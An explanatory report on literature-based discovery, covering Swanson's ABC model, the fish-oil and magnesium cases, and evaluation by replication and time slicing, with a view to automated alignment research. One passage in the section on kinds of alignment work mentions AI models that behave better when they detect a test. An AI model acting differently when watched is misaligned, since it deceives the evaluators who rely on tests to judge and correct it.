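# How well recombining existing literature can automate alignment research

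## What literature-based discovery and automated alignment research are

Literature-based discovery (LBD) finds new hypotheses by connecting published findings that nobody has yet connected in print. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, started it in 1986. He had noticed that one set of medical papers described what fish oil does to the blood, while another described the blood of people with Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder in which cold makes the small vessels of the fingers and toes close up. Together the two sets suggested that fish oil might treat the syndrome, but nobody seemed to have read them together. Other researchers have since written software that looks for such pairs, mostly for biomedicine.

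Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether they do. The field is young and draws on economics, psychology, computer security and philosophy, among other disciplines, so some of what it needs may already be published elsewhere. AI agents can now read papers and run experiments. An agent that proposes, runs and reports alignment experiments with little human direction is called an automated alignment researcher (AAR). How much progress such agents could make by recombining existing literature depends on how many of the connections they propose are correct, and on whether anyone can tell which ones are.

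### Undiscovered public knowledge

Swanson called what he had found "undiscovered public knowledge". Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, explains it as published knowledge that lies buried because researchers in separate fields are unaware of one another. Anyone could look up each piece, but the conclusion that follows from them is in no paper, and possibly nobody has drawn it.

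Specialisation produces this situation without anyone doing anything wrong. When a specialty grows too large for its members to follow, it splits, which keeps each person's reading manageable. *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, Swanson and Smalheiser's (1996) ten-year review of their own work, points out that the number of specialties therefore grows with the literature while the size of each does not. The number of possible combinations grows much faster. Ten specialties make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, and nobody has the job of reading across any particular pair. Swanson and Smalheiser call this a "connection explosion" and suspect that it is a bigger problem than the number of papers, which is the more familiar complaint.

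They look for two literatures that are complementary and noninteractive. Complementary means that their arguments fit together into something neither contains alone. Noninteractive means that neither cites the other and no third paper cites both. The fish-oil case met both conditions. In *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, Swanson (1987) compared 25 articles on how fish oil changes the blood with 34 articles on how similar changes might help Raynaud's patients, and found a chain of reasoning linking the two groups but no citations between them.

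Most LBD software looks for unnoticed chains, but these are only one kind of undiscovered public knowledge. *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* (Davies, 1989) also includes unread refutations in other fields, weak tests that would be convincing if combined, unrecognized analogies between problems, and unnoticed correlations. A hidden refutation could be worth as much as a new idea, since it would save researchers from testing something that another discipline has already shown to fail.

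### The ABC model

Those chains follow the ABC model. If some papers link A to B and others link B to C, then a link between A and C is worth proposing. In Swanson's case, A is fish oil, B is blood viscosity (the blood's resistance to flow), and C is Raynaud's syndrome. The fish-oil papers reported that eicosapentaenoic acid, a fatty acid in the oil, lowers blood viscosity, and the Raynaud's papers reported abnormally high blood viscosity in patients. No paper mentioned fish oil and Raynaud's together, but the two findings suggest that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. Another B is platelet aggregation, the clumping of the cell fragments that start a clot. Fish oil reduces it, and Raynaud's patients tend to have too much of it.

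Much of the work in this example happens outside the rule. "A is linked to B" records an association and drops its direction, so a substance that *thickened* the blood would have produced the same A–C proposal. A person had to notice that the oil pushes viscosity the right way. Nor does high viscosity in patients show that viscosity causes their symptoms. It might be a consequence, or a companion of something else, and then lowering it would do nothing for them. Swanson and Smalheiser are clear that the point of joining the two literatures is not to "prove" the A–C link, only to draw attention to an association that may deserve a study. (A trial with 32 patients later gave this one some support, as Swanson (1989) reported in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge*.)

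There are two ways to run the search. In open discovery, the user supplies only a starting term A, and the program looks for linking terms B and then for terms C that those lead to. *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a search tool of that name, presents Swanson's case as open discovery. A search on Raynaud's turned up a few reports of raised blood viscosity and stiffer red cells. A search of the literature on blood factors, leaving out titles that mentioned Raynaud's, then turned up fish oil. In closed discovery, the user supplies both A and C, suspecting that they are connected, and the program returns the B terms that might explain why. Swanson and Smalheiser label the starting problem C, but most later writers call any starting point A.

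Closed discovery is often called hypothesis testing or validation, including in the survey *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* (Kastrin, Cestnik and Lavrač, 2025). Both terms are too strong, because a closed search only finds published reasons to believe a hypothesis, and it will find some for nearly any pair of well-studied terms. Finding out whether fish oil helps patients, for example, still requires clinical testing.

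### The same model as a matrix

In *Quantifying and filtering knowledge generated by literature based discovery*, Preiss and Stevenson (2017) put the ABC model into a form that a computer can apply to a whole database at once. They number the terms and build a square table M, in which the entry in row *i* and column *j* is positive if some document links term *i* to term *j*, and zero otherwise. Multiplying M by itself gives M², whose entries count the routes from one term to another through exactly one linking term. If a pair of terms has a non-zero entry in M² and a zero in M, the literature connects them only indirectly, and the pair is a proposed link.

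Take four terms, and suppose that the literature contains only the links described above:

| M | Fish oil | Blood viscosity | Platelet aggregation | Raynaud's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fish oil** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Blood viscosity** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Platelet aggregation** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Raynaud's** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

To get the entry of M² for fish oil and Raynaud's, multiply the fish-oil row by the Raynaud's column, position by position, and add up: (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) + (1 × 1) + (0 × 0) = 2. The two routes run through viscosity and through platelets. Doing this for every pair gives:

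| M² | Fish oil | Blood viscosity | Platelet aggregation | Raynaud's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fish oil** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Blood viscosity** | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Platelet aggregation** | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Raynaud's** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The diagonal can be ignored because it only records that one can walk from a term to a neighbour and back. Preiss and Stevenson write the comparison as norm(M²) − norm(M), where "norm" turns every positive entry into 1. An entry of 1 in the result marks a proposed link. Pairs with a direct link but no indirect route come out as −1 and do not count. For chains with two linking terms, the formula becomes norm(M³) − norm(M²) − norm(M), and again only the positive entries count.

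The example produces two proposals, one linking fish oil to Raynaud's and the other linking blood viscosity to platelet aggregation. The second is much less interesting, since both are properties of blood and any haematologist would expect them to be related, but the arithmetic treats the two proposals alike. The problem is far worse in real databases, because words such as "patient" or "week" link to almost everything and so connect almost everything indirectly. In titles up to 2005 from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, Preiss and Stevenson count over 92,000 distinct words and over 561,000 pairs of words that share a title. Following every indirect connection among these words would produce more proposals than anyone could read, so a working system has to filter them, and any filter risks discarding good links along with bad ones.

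What counts as a "link" in M has changed since the 1980s. Swanson and Smalheiser's program Arrowsmith listed the words that the titles of two literatures had in common, minus a stoplist of about 5,000 uninformative ones, and left the user to judge them. Gordon and Dumais tried latent semantic indexing, a statistical technique that can match texts on related subjects even when they use different words. Titles together with abstracts became the most common input, according to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* (2019), which covers 176 papers. Other systems extracted relations instead of shared words. The program SemRep, which Preiss and Stevenson used, turns a sentence into a triple of subject, relation and object, and gives each term a concept number so that different senses stay separate. Without that step, they note, a program could connect mechanical ventilators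 to rhinovirus, because "cold" can mean either the common cold or chronic obstructive lung disease. A large set of triples forms a knowledge graph, with terms as points and relations as lines, and LBD then becomes the task of predicting which missing lines belong in the graph. Kastrin and colleagues describe several neural networks for this task. The language-model systems in their survey depart further from Swanson's scheme. One, SciMON, writes research ideas in full sentences and revises them until they differ enough from published work. Kastrin and colleagues expect language models to extend LBD beyond biomedicine, where it has stayed because PubMed's records are free and well organised, though in mid-2025 they still listed validation among the unsolved problems.

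### Alignment research and the parts of it to automate

Literature-based discovery (LBD) might be applied to alignment if it can work outside biomedicine, but "automating alignment research" covers several jobs that have little in common. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates these jobs by the skills an AI system would need.

Empirical research means designing and running experiments once someone has decided what to aim for. An example is finding out which training methods raise a model's score on a given alignment benchmark. Cotton-Barratt thinks this is the kind of research most obviously suited to current AI, and notes that automating it requires much the same skills as automating the research that makes AI more capable.

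Conceptual research is the theoretical or judgement-driven work of understanding what to aim for, how to get there and how to measure it. Designing a benchmark is an example. Experimenters usually do this themselves, and Cotton-Barratt concedes that in practice it is closely tied to empirical work and often the hardest part of it. He still classifies it as conceptual research because it is easy to imagine machines automating the rest of the experiment and leaving this part undone. Conceptual work is harder to automate because it lacks a signal of progress that anyone can verify.

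Direct alignment work means making a particular AI system better aligned, for instance by auditing the data it will be trained on. Cotton-Barratt compares empirical work to science and direct work to engineering.

A proposed link between fields can require more than one of these kinds of work. Suppose a program connects research on surprise factory inspections with the problem of AI models that behave better when they detect a test. An agent could immediately investigate part of this link by varying how recognisable the tests are and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. But someone must also decide which behaviour to measure, and whether a good score would mean that the model is well aligned or only that it didn't detect the test. Those decisions are conceptual work that the factory research doesn't cover. At its best, then, the ABC model supplies alignment research with hypotheses,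 and how much of the remaining work a machine can do depends on the kind of work each hypothesis requires.

### Measuring how good the proposals are

Claims about LBD systems, and about the people or models who judge their output, come as percentages that are easy to mix up. For example, a hypothetical system might consider 1,000 candidate links, of which 50 are correct, and accept 135 links.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
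|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct links** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **Wrong links** | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| **Total** | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

- **Base rate:** the share of correct links among all candidates before any selection, 50 out of 1,000, or 5%.
- **Recall:** the share of all correct links that the system accepted, 40 out of 50, or 80%.
- **Specificity:** the share of wrong links that it rejected, 855 out of 950, or 90%.
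- **False-positive rate:** the share of wrong links that it accepted, 95 out of 950, or 10%. It is always one minus specificity.
- **Precision:** the share of accepted links that are correct, 40 out of 135, or about 30%.

Seven out of ten accepted links are wrong in this example, even though the false-positive rate is only 10%, because a tenth of the wrong candidates outnumbers all the correct ones. If half the candidates were correct, the same system would accept 400 correct links and 50 wrong ones, a precision of 89%, with no change in its ability to tell correct links from wrong ones. A precision figure from one collection of candidates therefore does not apply to another with a different base rate, and nobody knows the base rate for links between alignment and distant disciplines.

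The table also assumes that someone knows which links are wrong, but usually nobody does, so precision depends on the test used to measure it. Preiss and Stevenson use time slicing, which means they generate links from papers published up to a cut-off date and count as correct only those that appear in later papers. They acknowledge that a true link may be discovered after the years they checked, or never be published because everyone in the field thinks it obvious. Under this test, the "wrong" row contains unconfirmed links, an unknown share of which are true. The test can also count a false link as correct if a later paper mistakenly asserts it.

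### Four questions about a proposed link

A single percentage also doesn't show what "correct" means. It could mean that a proposed link is new, that it is true, that it is useful, or that somebody already knew it, and any one of these implies very little about the others.

A connection is new if nobody has published it, so a literature search can go a long way towards settling whether it is new. But the search depends on its vocabulary. Preiss and Stevenson found that the standard medical thesaurus lists "Raynaud disease" and "Raynaud phenomenon" as separate concepts, so a program that relies on the thesaurus can miss connections filed under the other name. It could also report a connection as new when it has already been published under that name. Such problems are likely to be greater between economics and machine learning than within a single discipline. A search can also produce a new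 explanation for a known connection. When Swanson and Smalheiser examined oestrogen and Alzheimer's disease, other researchers had already reported the association, but Swanson and Smalheiser could add a possible mechanism.

Confirming a link proposed by literature-based discovery requires an experiment, a trial or a proof, however many linking terms support it. Further reading can make the link more or less plausible, and may turn up a result that refutes it.

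Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues, four LBD practitioners writing for the OECD, say the goal is to find hypotheses that a scientist in the field would find interesting, non-trivial and worth studying, rather than merely novel ones. They see a trade-off: the further a hypothesis departs from current knowledge, the more surprising it is and, other things being equal, the less likely it is to be true. For example, if the steroid dexamethasone helps patients with COVID-19, similar steroids may help too. That is quite likely to be true, but people can think of it without a computer. A system can therefore raise its precision by proposing obvious links, so high precision alone is weak evidence that it would help anyone do research.

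Swanson and Smalheiser distinguish public knowledge, which is in the published record, from private knowledge, which is in people's heads. They limit their claims to public knowledge because there is no way to tell whether an A–C link has ever occurred to someone. Whether someone already knew of the link hardly matters to a doctor treating a patient, but it matters more when the link is used as evidence of what a machine can do, because a program that searches papers cannot distinguish a new idea from one that specialists have discussed for years without publishing. Alignment researchers do much of their thinking in blog posts, private documents and conversations inside companies, so people in the field may already know much that isn't in the journals.

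## What became of the best-known literature-based discoveries

Swanson and Smalheiser's proposed links involve particular substances and diseases, and the oldest dates from 1986, so other researchers have had time to test them. Of the six best-known links, two have some support from clinical trials, and a large trial found evidence against a third. The other three are unconfirmed, mostly because nobody has run a good enough test.

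### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

DiGiacomo and colleagues (1989) published the main trial as *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*. They randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or an olive-oil placebo. The fish-oil capsules supplied almost 4 grams a day of eicosapentaenoic acid, the fatty acid in Swanson's argument, and 2.64 grams of a related one. At each visit the researchers exposed the patients' fingers to water as cold as 10 °C and timed how long the blood flow took to stop.

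After six weeks, the median time before an attack in the fish-oil group had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes. Only patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs by itself rather than with another disease such as scleroderma, benefited. The clearest comparison is among patients with primary disease who had an attack in the first session. At the six- or 12-week visit, the cold no longer triggered an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil.

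These results are encouraging, but they come from very few people. DiGiacomo and colleagues give the comparison of five with one a p-value of 0.05, meaning that a gap this large would turn up about one time in 20 if the oil did nothing. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for counts this small, gives about 0.16 for the same numbers. If two patients had responded differently, the gap could have shrunk by more than half. The failure in secondary disease is no more certain, since at most 12 of the 32 patients had that form and a real benefit could easily be missed in so small a group.

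A longer time before an attack also doesn't show that thinner blood caused the delay. DiGiacomo and colleagues said they tried the oil because omega-3 fatty acids, among other effects, help blood vessels respond to a shortage of blood. Their results support Swanson's link between fish oil (A) and Raynaud's syndrome (C), but his explanation that the oil works by lowering blood viscosity could still be wrong.

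### Magnesium and migraine

In 1988 Swanson proposed eleven indirect connections between magnesium deficiency and migraine. Trials of this idea have included far more people than trials of the fish oil idea, but their results conflict. *The Role of Magnesium in Neurological Disorders* (Kirkland, Sarlo and Holton, 2018) reviews the results, including two meta-analyses, which pool data from separate trials.

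In 2014, Choi and Parmar pooled five randomised trials of intravenous magnesium for migraine. Half an hour after treatment, 7% fewer patients had relief with magnesium than in the comparison groups, but this difference was not statistically significant. Side effects were 37% more common with magnesium. (Kirkland and colleagues report the difference in relief as an odds ratio of −0.07, but odds ratios cannot be negative, so it is presumably a difference between two percentages.) Some of the comparison groups received other migraine drugs, so magnesium may still have some effect even if it works no better than those drugs.

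Two years later Chiu and colleagues pooled a larger set of trials, including some published in Chinese. In 11 trials of intravenous magnesium, they found significant relief within 45 minutes, at two hours and at 24 hours. In ten trials of oral magnesium to prevent migraine, attacks became less frequent and less intense. Kirkland and colleagues give more weight to this analysis because of its size. But pooling small trials does not correct their flaws, and Kirkland and colleagues still ask for larger randomised trials with standard designs.

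The evidence that magnesium helps prevent migraine has been rated Grade C, or "possibly effective", based on five trials published between 1990 and 2016. In those trials, the number of days with migraine fell by 22% to 43%. The benefit is modest by clinical standards, but it is a respectable result for a hypothesis that began with an information scientist reading titles.

Several groups have found lower magnesium levels in the blood, saliva and spinal fluid of people with migraine, both during attacks and between them. That fits Swanson's proposal that magnesium deficiency could cause migraine, but it would also fit if migraine itself uses up magnesium.

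### The four less familiar hypotheses

The case that went worst was oestrogen and Alzheimer's disease. Women who took oestrogen after the menopause seemed to develop the disease less often, and Swanson and Smalheiser had proposed a mechanism for this known association. The Women's Health Initiative Memory Study then tested the treatment in a large placebo-controlled trial with American women aged 65 and over. In 2003 its researchers reported that oestrogen combined with progestin roughly doubled the risk of dementia, and a year later they reported that oestrogen alone did not reduce the risk.

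The earlier pattern probably arose because women who chose hormone treatment were already healthier and better educated. If so, the association was misleading, and a plausible mechanism made it look stronger than it was. The mechanism could still be real, because a substance can protect nerve cells in one way and do more harm in another. The trial showed that starting hormones at 65 or later does not prevent dementia, but it leaves open what happens when women start nearer the menopause.

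Indomethacin is an anti-inflammatory painkiller. The idea of a connection between it and Alzheimer's disease also predated Swanson and Smalheiser's paper, and a small trial had already suggested that the drug slowed mental decline. A later one-year trial found no clear benefit but was also too small to rule one out. In larger trials, related drugs failed to slow the disease. This makes it less likely that indomethacin has a useful effect, although those trials didn't test it directly.

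The other two hypotheses are harder to judge. Swanson proposed that arginine, an amino acid found in food, could raise the body's level of somatomedin C, a hormone that promotes growth. Bekhuis lists this among the overlooked relationships for which Swanson found evidence, but she means evidence in the papers he connected, which is not an independent test. The last hypothesis links schizophrenia to phospholipase A2, a family of enzymes that break down fats in cell membranes. Researchers have reported unusual activity of these enzymes in patients, but that doesn't show that the enzymes help cause the illness.

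| Hypothesis | Proposed link | Best later test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome | Fish oil thins the blood and so reduces attacks | Randomised trial with 32 patients, by DiGiacomo and colleagues | Some support in primary disease, none in secondary |
| Magnesium and migraine | Magnesium deficiency contributes to migraine | Two meta-analyses, reviewed by Kirkland and colleagues | Possibly effective as prevention; conflicting results for intravenous treatment |
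| Oestrogen and Alzheimer's disease | A mechanism by which oestrogen might protect the brain | Women's Health Initiative Memory Study | No protection when treatment starts at 65 or later, and harm from the combined treatment |
| Indomethacin and Alzheimer's disease | Mechanisms connecting the drug with the disease | Small trials, and larger ones of related drugs | Benefit unconfirmed and now less likely |
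| Arginine and somatomedin C | Arginine raises the level of the hormone | No decisive trial | Unconfirmed |
| Phospholipase A2 and schizophrenia | The enzymes play a part in the illness | Comparisons of patients with healthy people | Association reported, causal role unconfirmed |

Bekhuis wrote in 2006 that clinical researchers had independently validated much of Swanson's work. That is generous for fish oil and magnesium, where the evidence is moderate, and untrue for the other four.

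### How new the discoveries were

The magnesium hypothesis did better than most in trials, but it also had the clearest predecessor. Swanson (2011) recounts in *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries* that a German doctor named Vosgerau reported in 1973 that injections of magnesium glutamate quickly ended migraine attacks in ten patients. A writer named Simon had claimed the same success even earlier, in six sentences of a 1967 book on the pharmacology of magnesium. Only two papers cited Vosgerau's article in the fifteen years after it appeared. As late as 1987, a search of Medline, now the core of PubMed, for titles containing both "migraine" and "magnesium" returned only his article.

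Swanson's 1988 paper discussed Vosgerau, Simon and two other early reports of a connection between magnesium and migraine. Because the connection was already in print, it was not his discovery by the strict definition of LBD. He could claim as new only the eleven indirect routes by which magnesium might affect migraine.

Swanson argued that reviving a neglected finding is still worthwhile, and his case is good. A forgotten paper may contain a preliminary test, whereas a link inferred from two separate literatures starts with no direct evidence. Vosgerau's test was weak, since it had only ten patients and migraine attacks also end by themselves, but it provided some evidence. The old result and the new mechanism can also support each other. Swanson guessed that doctors ignored Vosgerau because in 1973 nobody knew enough about how magnesium could affect migraine, and that eleven possible pathways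 made the result easier to take seriously.

The citations are consistent with that. Before 1988, Vosgerau's paper had two citations, and two papers from 1985, by Altura and by Jain and colleagues, had none. Over the next ten years the three collected about 57, and all but two of the citing articles also cited Swanson. The 1985 papers had hardly had time to attract notice, so their lack of early citations means little. Vosgerau's two citations in fifteen years are stronger evidence of neglect. But many papers are neglected because they deserve it, and neglect doesn't show that a finding is true.

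The link between fish oil and Raynaud's has a less obvious predecessor. Ronald Kostoff, who worked on text mining at the US Office of Naval Research, reviewed the earlier literature with several co-authors. Their *Literature-Related Discovery* (Kostoff, Block et al., 2007) calls the link "an incremental discovery at best". They point out that medical journals had carried many papers on fish oil and the circulation since the late 1970s. A 1984 paper by Woodcock and colleagues reported in its title that fish oil had a beneficial effect on blood viscosity in peripheral vascular disease, a category that often includes Raynaud's. Kostoff and his co-authors find it hard to believe that none of the many people who studied fish oil and blood viscosity thought of Raynaud's.

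Swanson claimed only that nobody had published the link between fish oil and Raynaud's, though somebody may have thought of it, and Kostoff and colleagues concede that none of the papers they quote mentions Raynaud's. Woodcock's patients had diseased arteries, while the vessels in Raynaud's close up in response to cold, so the step from one to the other is short but not automatic. Kostoff and colleagues also had a rival method to promote. Later in the same review they list about 130 "potential discoveries" of their own for Raynaud's, including fish oil. Their objection is fair as a point about distance, because Swanson joined two neighbouring parts of medicine. The case gives little evidence on whether the same method can join fields as far apart as economics and machine learning.

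Kostoff had a stronger case against LitLinker. The program's developers, Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt, had run it on papers published before 2004 and presented one example discovery each for Alzheimer's disease, migraine and schizophrenia. In a 2007 letter to the *Journal of Biomedical Informatics*, Kostoff argued that all three links were already known. He summarised his search in a book chapter, *Where is the Discovery in Literature-Based Discovery?* (Kostoff, 2008). Using only the developers' terms, with no synonyms, he found several earlier publications for the Alzheimer's and migraine examples and an earlier patent for the schizophrenia one. The patent is the weakest evidence, since patents often make very broad claims, as he notes.

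Pratt and Yetisgen-Yildiz (2007) replied in the same issue with *Response to "Validating discovery in literature-based discovery"*. Moreau (2023), in *Literature-based discovery*, still treats Kostoff's point as proven. Moreau adds that nobody questioned the three cases before the letter, although the developers had studied them in detail and the journal's reviewers had presumably checked them.

Part of the trouble was that LitLinker used the subject headings that indexers assign to each medical paper. Indexers leave things out, so the program could miss a treatment mentioned only in a paper's abstract. Kostoff found the same fault in other systems. In one demonstration, the developers had reported that no paper in a sample of 13,423 directly connected hearing loss with macular degeneration, an eye disease. Kostoff searched the same sample by text as well as by heading and found 13 that did.

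Any of these links can still be true if an earlier paper had already made it, and data in that paper would make the link more believable. But the earlier paper weakens claims about what the software can do. A program that rediscovers published connections is working as a search engine, which may be useful, but its developers should not count the results as discoveries.

Kostoff also suggests that when a link really is absent from the literature, researchers may have already thought of it and seen no point in pursuing it. One system found similarities between Huntington's disease and diabetes, and its developers suggested insulin as a treatment for Huntington's. A specialist told Kostoff that the problem in Huntington's lies in how the body releases insulin, so there was no reason to expect injections to treat the disease. One specialist's opinion doesn't settle the question as a trial could,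 and the link remains unconfirmed. But researchers rarely publish the ideas they dismiss, so a gap between two literatures can look more promising to outsiders than to the people who work in those fields.

### Why the cases give no success rate

Two of the six hypotheses in the table have support from trials, but six cases are too few to establish that LBD has a precision of about a third. Even if they were a random sample of everything the method proposes, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 4% to 78%.

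The best-known cases are also not a random sample. Swanson and Smalheiser chose which hypotheses to publish, and there is no count of the candidates they considered and dropped. The same two supported links could have come from ten candidates or ten thousand. Later successes have the same problem. Baricitinib, an arthritis drug that researchers proposed for COVID-19 with the help of software, is another success without a count of the candidates that failed.

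Kostoff and colleagues' list for Raynaud's gives some idea of how large the denominator could be. To compile it they looked through roughly 270,000 phrases from the medical literature of 1975 to 1985. Beside fish oil it includes guar gum, agar-agar, a Chinese herbal extract and the hormone secretin. If fish oil really works, that is one supported link out of about 130 for a single disease, and the others are mostly unconfirmed rather than wrong. Kostoff himself says that nobody can estimate the precision of such a list until much more testing has taken place, or its recall without knowing how many discoveries there are to make. In 2008 he knew of no major clinical trial of any hypothesis that came from LBD. (He evidently did not count the magnesium trials, perhaps because doctors had tried magnesium before Swanson wrote about it.)

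The cases also don't show how much the method contributed. Swanson made his first discoveries largely by reading. He says that even with Arrowsmith, it generally takes human expertise to recognise which shared terms could belong to a real biological pathway. An unusually good reader might have done as well with a mediocre list of shared terms.

Swanson also had a personal reason to read carefully. Moreau points out that he suffered from both Raynaud's and migraine, and asks how far this motivated the two discoveries. He may have spent far more effort on these diseases than anyone would spend on a pair of subjects picked by a program, and he probably knew a good deal about them before he began. For three decades, developers have tested their own systems on the same two cases, usually knowing the answer they were looking for.

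The same reservations apply to any anecdote about an AI agent that found a useful alignment idea in another discipline. Estimating a success rate from it would require knowing how many ideas the agent proposed, who picked this one, and what that person already knew.

Swanson once tried to start from a fairer sample. The medical thesaurus of 2002 contained 9,284 disease terms and 32,726 substance terms, which make more than 300 million possible pairs. He drew terms from both lists at random, discarded the unsuitable ones, and searched the literature from 1965 to 1987 for all 846 combinations of the remaining 47 diseases and 18 substances. He found no papers for 789 of them. He then looked for pairs with only a few papers that hardly anyone had cited, and found eight such papers on five pairs. The next step was to search the literature after 1988 to see what had become of these findings, but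 poor health kept him from finishing the work.

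## Tests of the older systems against later publications

Swanson's unfinished sample would have shown what happens to links that nobody picked for being interesting. Other researchers have studied the same question by giving a program only old papers and comparing its proposals with later discoveries. In replication, they look for one particular discovery among the proposals, and in time slicing, they check every proposal against the later literature. Time slicing mostly gives a precision far below 1%, but such low figures are hard to interpret.

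### Replication

To replicate the fish-oil discovery, a researcher gives a program only papers from before 1986, enters "Raynaud's" and looks for fish oil in the list it returns. The higher fish oil ranks, the better the result. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* reports that this is by far the most common test in the field. It is easy to set up because Swanson's papers describe his discoveries in enough detail to supply both the cut-off dates and the answers. But *The effect of word sense disambiguation accuracy on literature based discovery* found fewer than ten published discoveries that it could use.

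The right answer can also be a long way down the list. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, built a network from 12.9 million medical records, linking two terms whenever the same record mentioned both. He then ranked terms by the number of relationships they shared with a starting term. Fish oil came 1,025th for Raynaud's and magnesium came 166th for migraine. The network had 112,805 terms, so both were in the top 1%, but a doctor would have had to read 1,024 other suggestions before reaching fish oil. The high-ranking terms included "blood", "development", "females" and "males". (This was not a strict replication, since Wren's records ran to 2003 and included papers that already connected each pair.)

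Wren had a method for pushing such general words down. Mutual information, in the form he used, is the probability that two terms appear in the same record, divided by the probability expected if they were unrelated:

P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

A route from A through B to C gets the lower of the scores for its two steps, because it is only as strong as the weaker step, and the program averages these scores over all the routes. For migraine, this brought up nausea, dizziness and the migraine drug sumatriptan, which are relevant but already well known. Fish oil fell to 1,512th and magnesium to 458th. Yet on 50 terms picked at random, the new method was much better than simple counting at putting strong known associations near the top, though Wren also used mutual information to measure the strength of those associations, which favoured his method. He doubted that replicating Swanson was a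 sensible way to judge performance, since it assumes that Swanson's route was the correct one.

A program can also find the right answer for the wrong reasons. When Preiss and Stevenson tried to replicate seven discoveries, their program connected Raynaud's with fish oil, but through the terms "operating theatre" and "set of teeth". It missed blood viscosity, partly because it had not recognised all the synonyms and partly because SemRep had not extracted the necessary relations. Preiss, Stevenson and Gaizauskas (2015) had reported the same problem in *Exploring relation types for literature-based discovery*, where the linking terms were "patient" and "volunteer helper". A researcher who checks only whether fish oil is on the list would count both results as successes. When Preiss and Stevenson filtered out unhelpful types of term, they removed "operating theatre" and "set of teeth", and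 so lost the fish-oil link too. They reasonably treat this as an improvement, although it counts as a failure in a replication test.

Such accidental successes are common because general words connect almost all terms indirectly. "Blood", for example, appears in 17.5% of Wren's records. A program that lists enough terms will therefore almost always include the right one.

Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt (2008), in *Evaluation of Literature-Based Discovery Systems*, warn that developers who know the answer can adjust a program until it finds the famous cases, without making it any better at finding others. (A language model's training data may also contain the answer.) Pyysalo, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *LION LBD*, tested a system for cancer research on five of Swanson and Smalheiser's discoveries and five recent ones from cancer biology, and tried 48 ways of scoring the candidates. For the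 older discoveries, the median rank of the right answer was 5th under the best scoring rule and 41,837th under the worst. A developer testing only on those discoveries would have chosen the best rule, but its median rank on the cancer discoveries was 125th. A plainer rule, based on counting sentences, had a median rank of 8th on the older discoveries and 15th on the cancer ones.

Pyysalo and colleagues also had trouble finding suitable test cases. They began with 50 recent cancer discoveries that each formed a chain of three concepts. Only 16 met a strict standard, under which each of the two steps had appeared in at least 100 earlier papers and the link between the first and last concepts had appeared in few or none. By that standard, an ABC program could have anticipated about a third of the 50. They then removed the links that experts thought obvious or not new enough, which left five.

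### Time slicing

Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt wanted to test everything their program LitLinker proposed. They ran the program on papers published before 2004, using Alzheimer's disease, migraine and schizophrenia as starting terms. For each disease, they then listed every drug, chemical or gene that appeared alongside it in a paper from the next 21 months but in no earlier paper. A proposal counted as correct if it was on this list. They later repeated the test with ten randomly selected diseases and a period of 31 months. The procedure is automatic, so researchers can use it on any number of starting terms and to compare systems.

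Preiss and Stevenson applied it to the whole of Medline. Their program proposed links from papers published through 2005. For the answer key, they used SemRep to extract relations from abstracts published between 2006 and 2015 and removed every pair that had already appeared, which left 1,193,495 new pairs. The table gives their results for routes with one linking term.

| Filter | Proposed links | In the answer key | Precision | Recall | Average proposals per term |
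|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms merged, nothing removed | 1,049,250,170 | 526,363 | 0.05% | 44.1% | 11,131 |
| 70 unhelpful types of term removed | 386,952,997 | 268,327 | 0.07% | 22.5% | 6,099 |
| Only drugs, genes, disorders, physiology and anatomy | 243,218,893 | 190,072 | 0.08% | 15.9% | 4,952 |
| Connections of very well-connected terms removed | 131,199,050 | 213,193 | 0.16% | 17.9% | 2,232 |

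With synonyms merged and no other filter, about one proposal in 2,000 appeared in a later abstract. The filter that did best on this test raised the rate to about one in 600 by discarding connections involving terms, such as "patient", that connect to a great many others. But it also discarded about 60% of the links that later papers confirmed. In the replication test, the same filter recovered only three of the seven known discoveries through a single linking term.

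Longer chains produced far more proposals per match. With only synonyms merged, allowing two linking terms as well as one added about 2.7 billion proposals but fewer than 8,000 matches, or roughly one match per 338,000 additional proposals. Preiss and Stevenson recommend longer chains only when someone already suspects a particular connection and the program cannot find a shorter one.

### What "confirmed" and "unconfirmed" mean here

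Time slicing cannot distinguish a wrong link from one that nobody has studied yet, as *Neural networks for open and closed Literature-based Discovery* also points out. In Preiss and Stevenson's test, the answer key has about 1.2 million pairs, and the program proposed over a billion. Even if the proposals had included every pair in the key, precision would have been only 0.11%. The program achieved 0.05%, nearly half of that maximum. With the best filter, it achieved 0.16% out of a possible 0.91%. The low precision therefore mostly reflects how little researchers can study in ten years compared with how much a program can propose, and it does not show how many of the other billion links are false.

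The matches are no more reliable as a sign of truth. Moreau points out that an answer key made from terms that appear together is mostly noise. Ebola virus and professional burnout count as a discovery because some paper mentioned both, and Alzheimer's disease and "elderly" could count as one too. Henry and McInnes (2019) built a key of this kind in *Indirect association and ranking hypotheses for literature based discovery*, and one of their examples of a pair counted as true links scars on the tonsils to "age differences".

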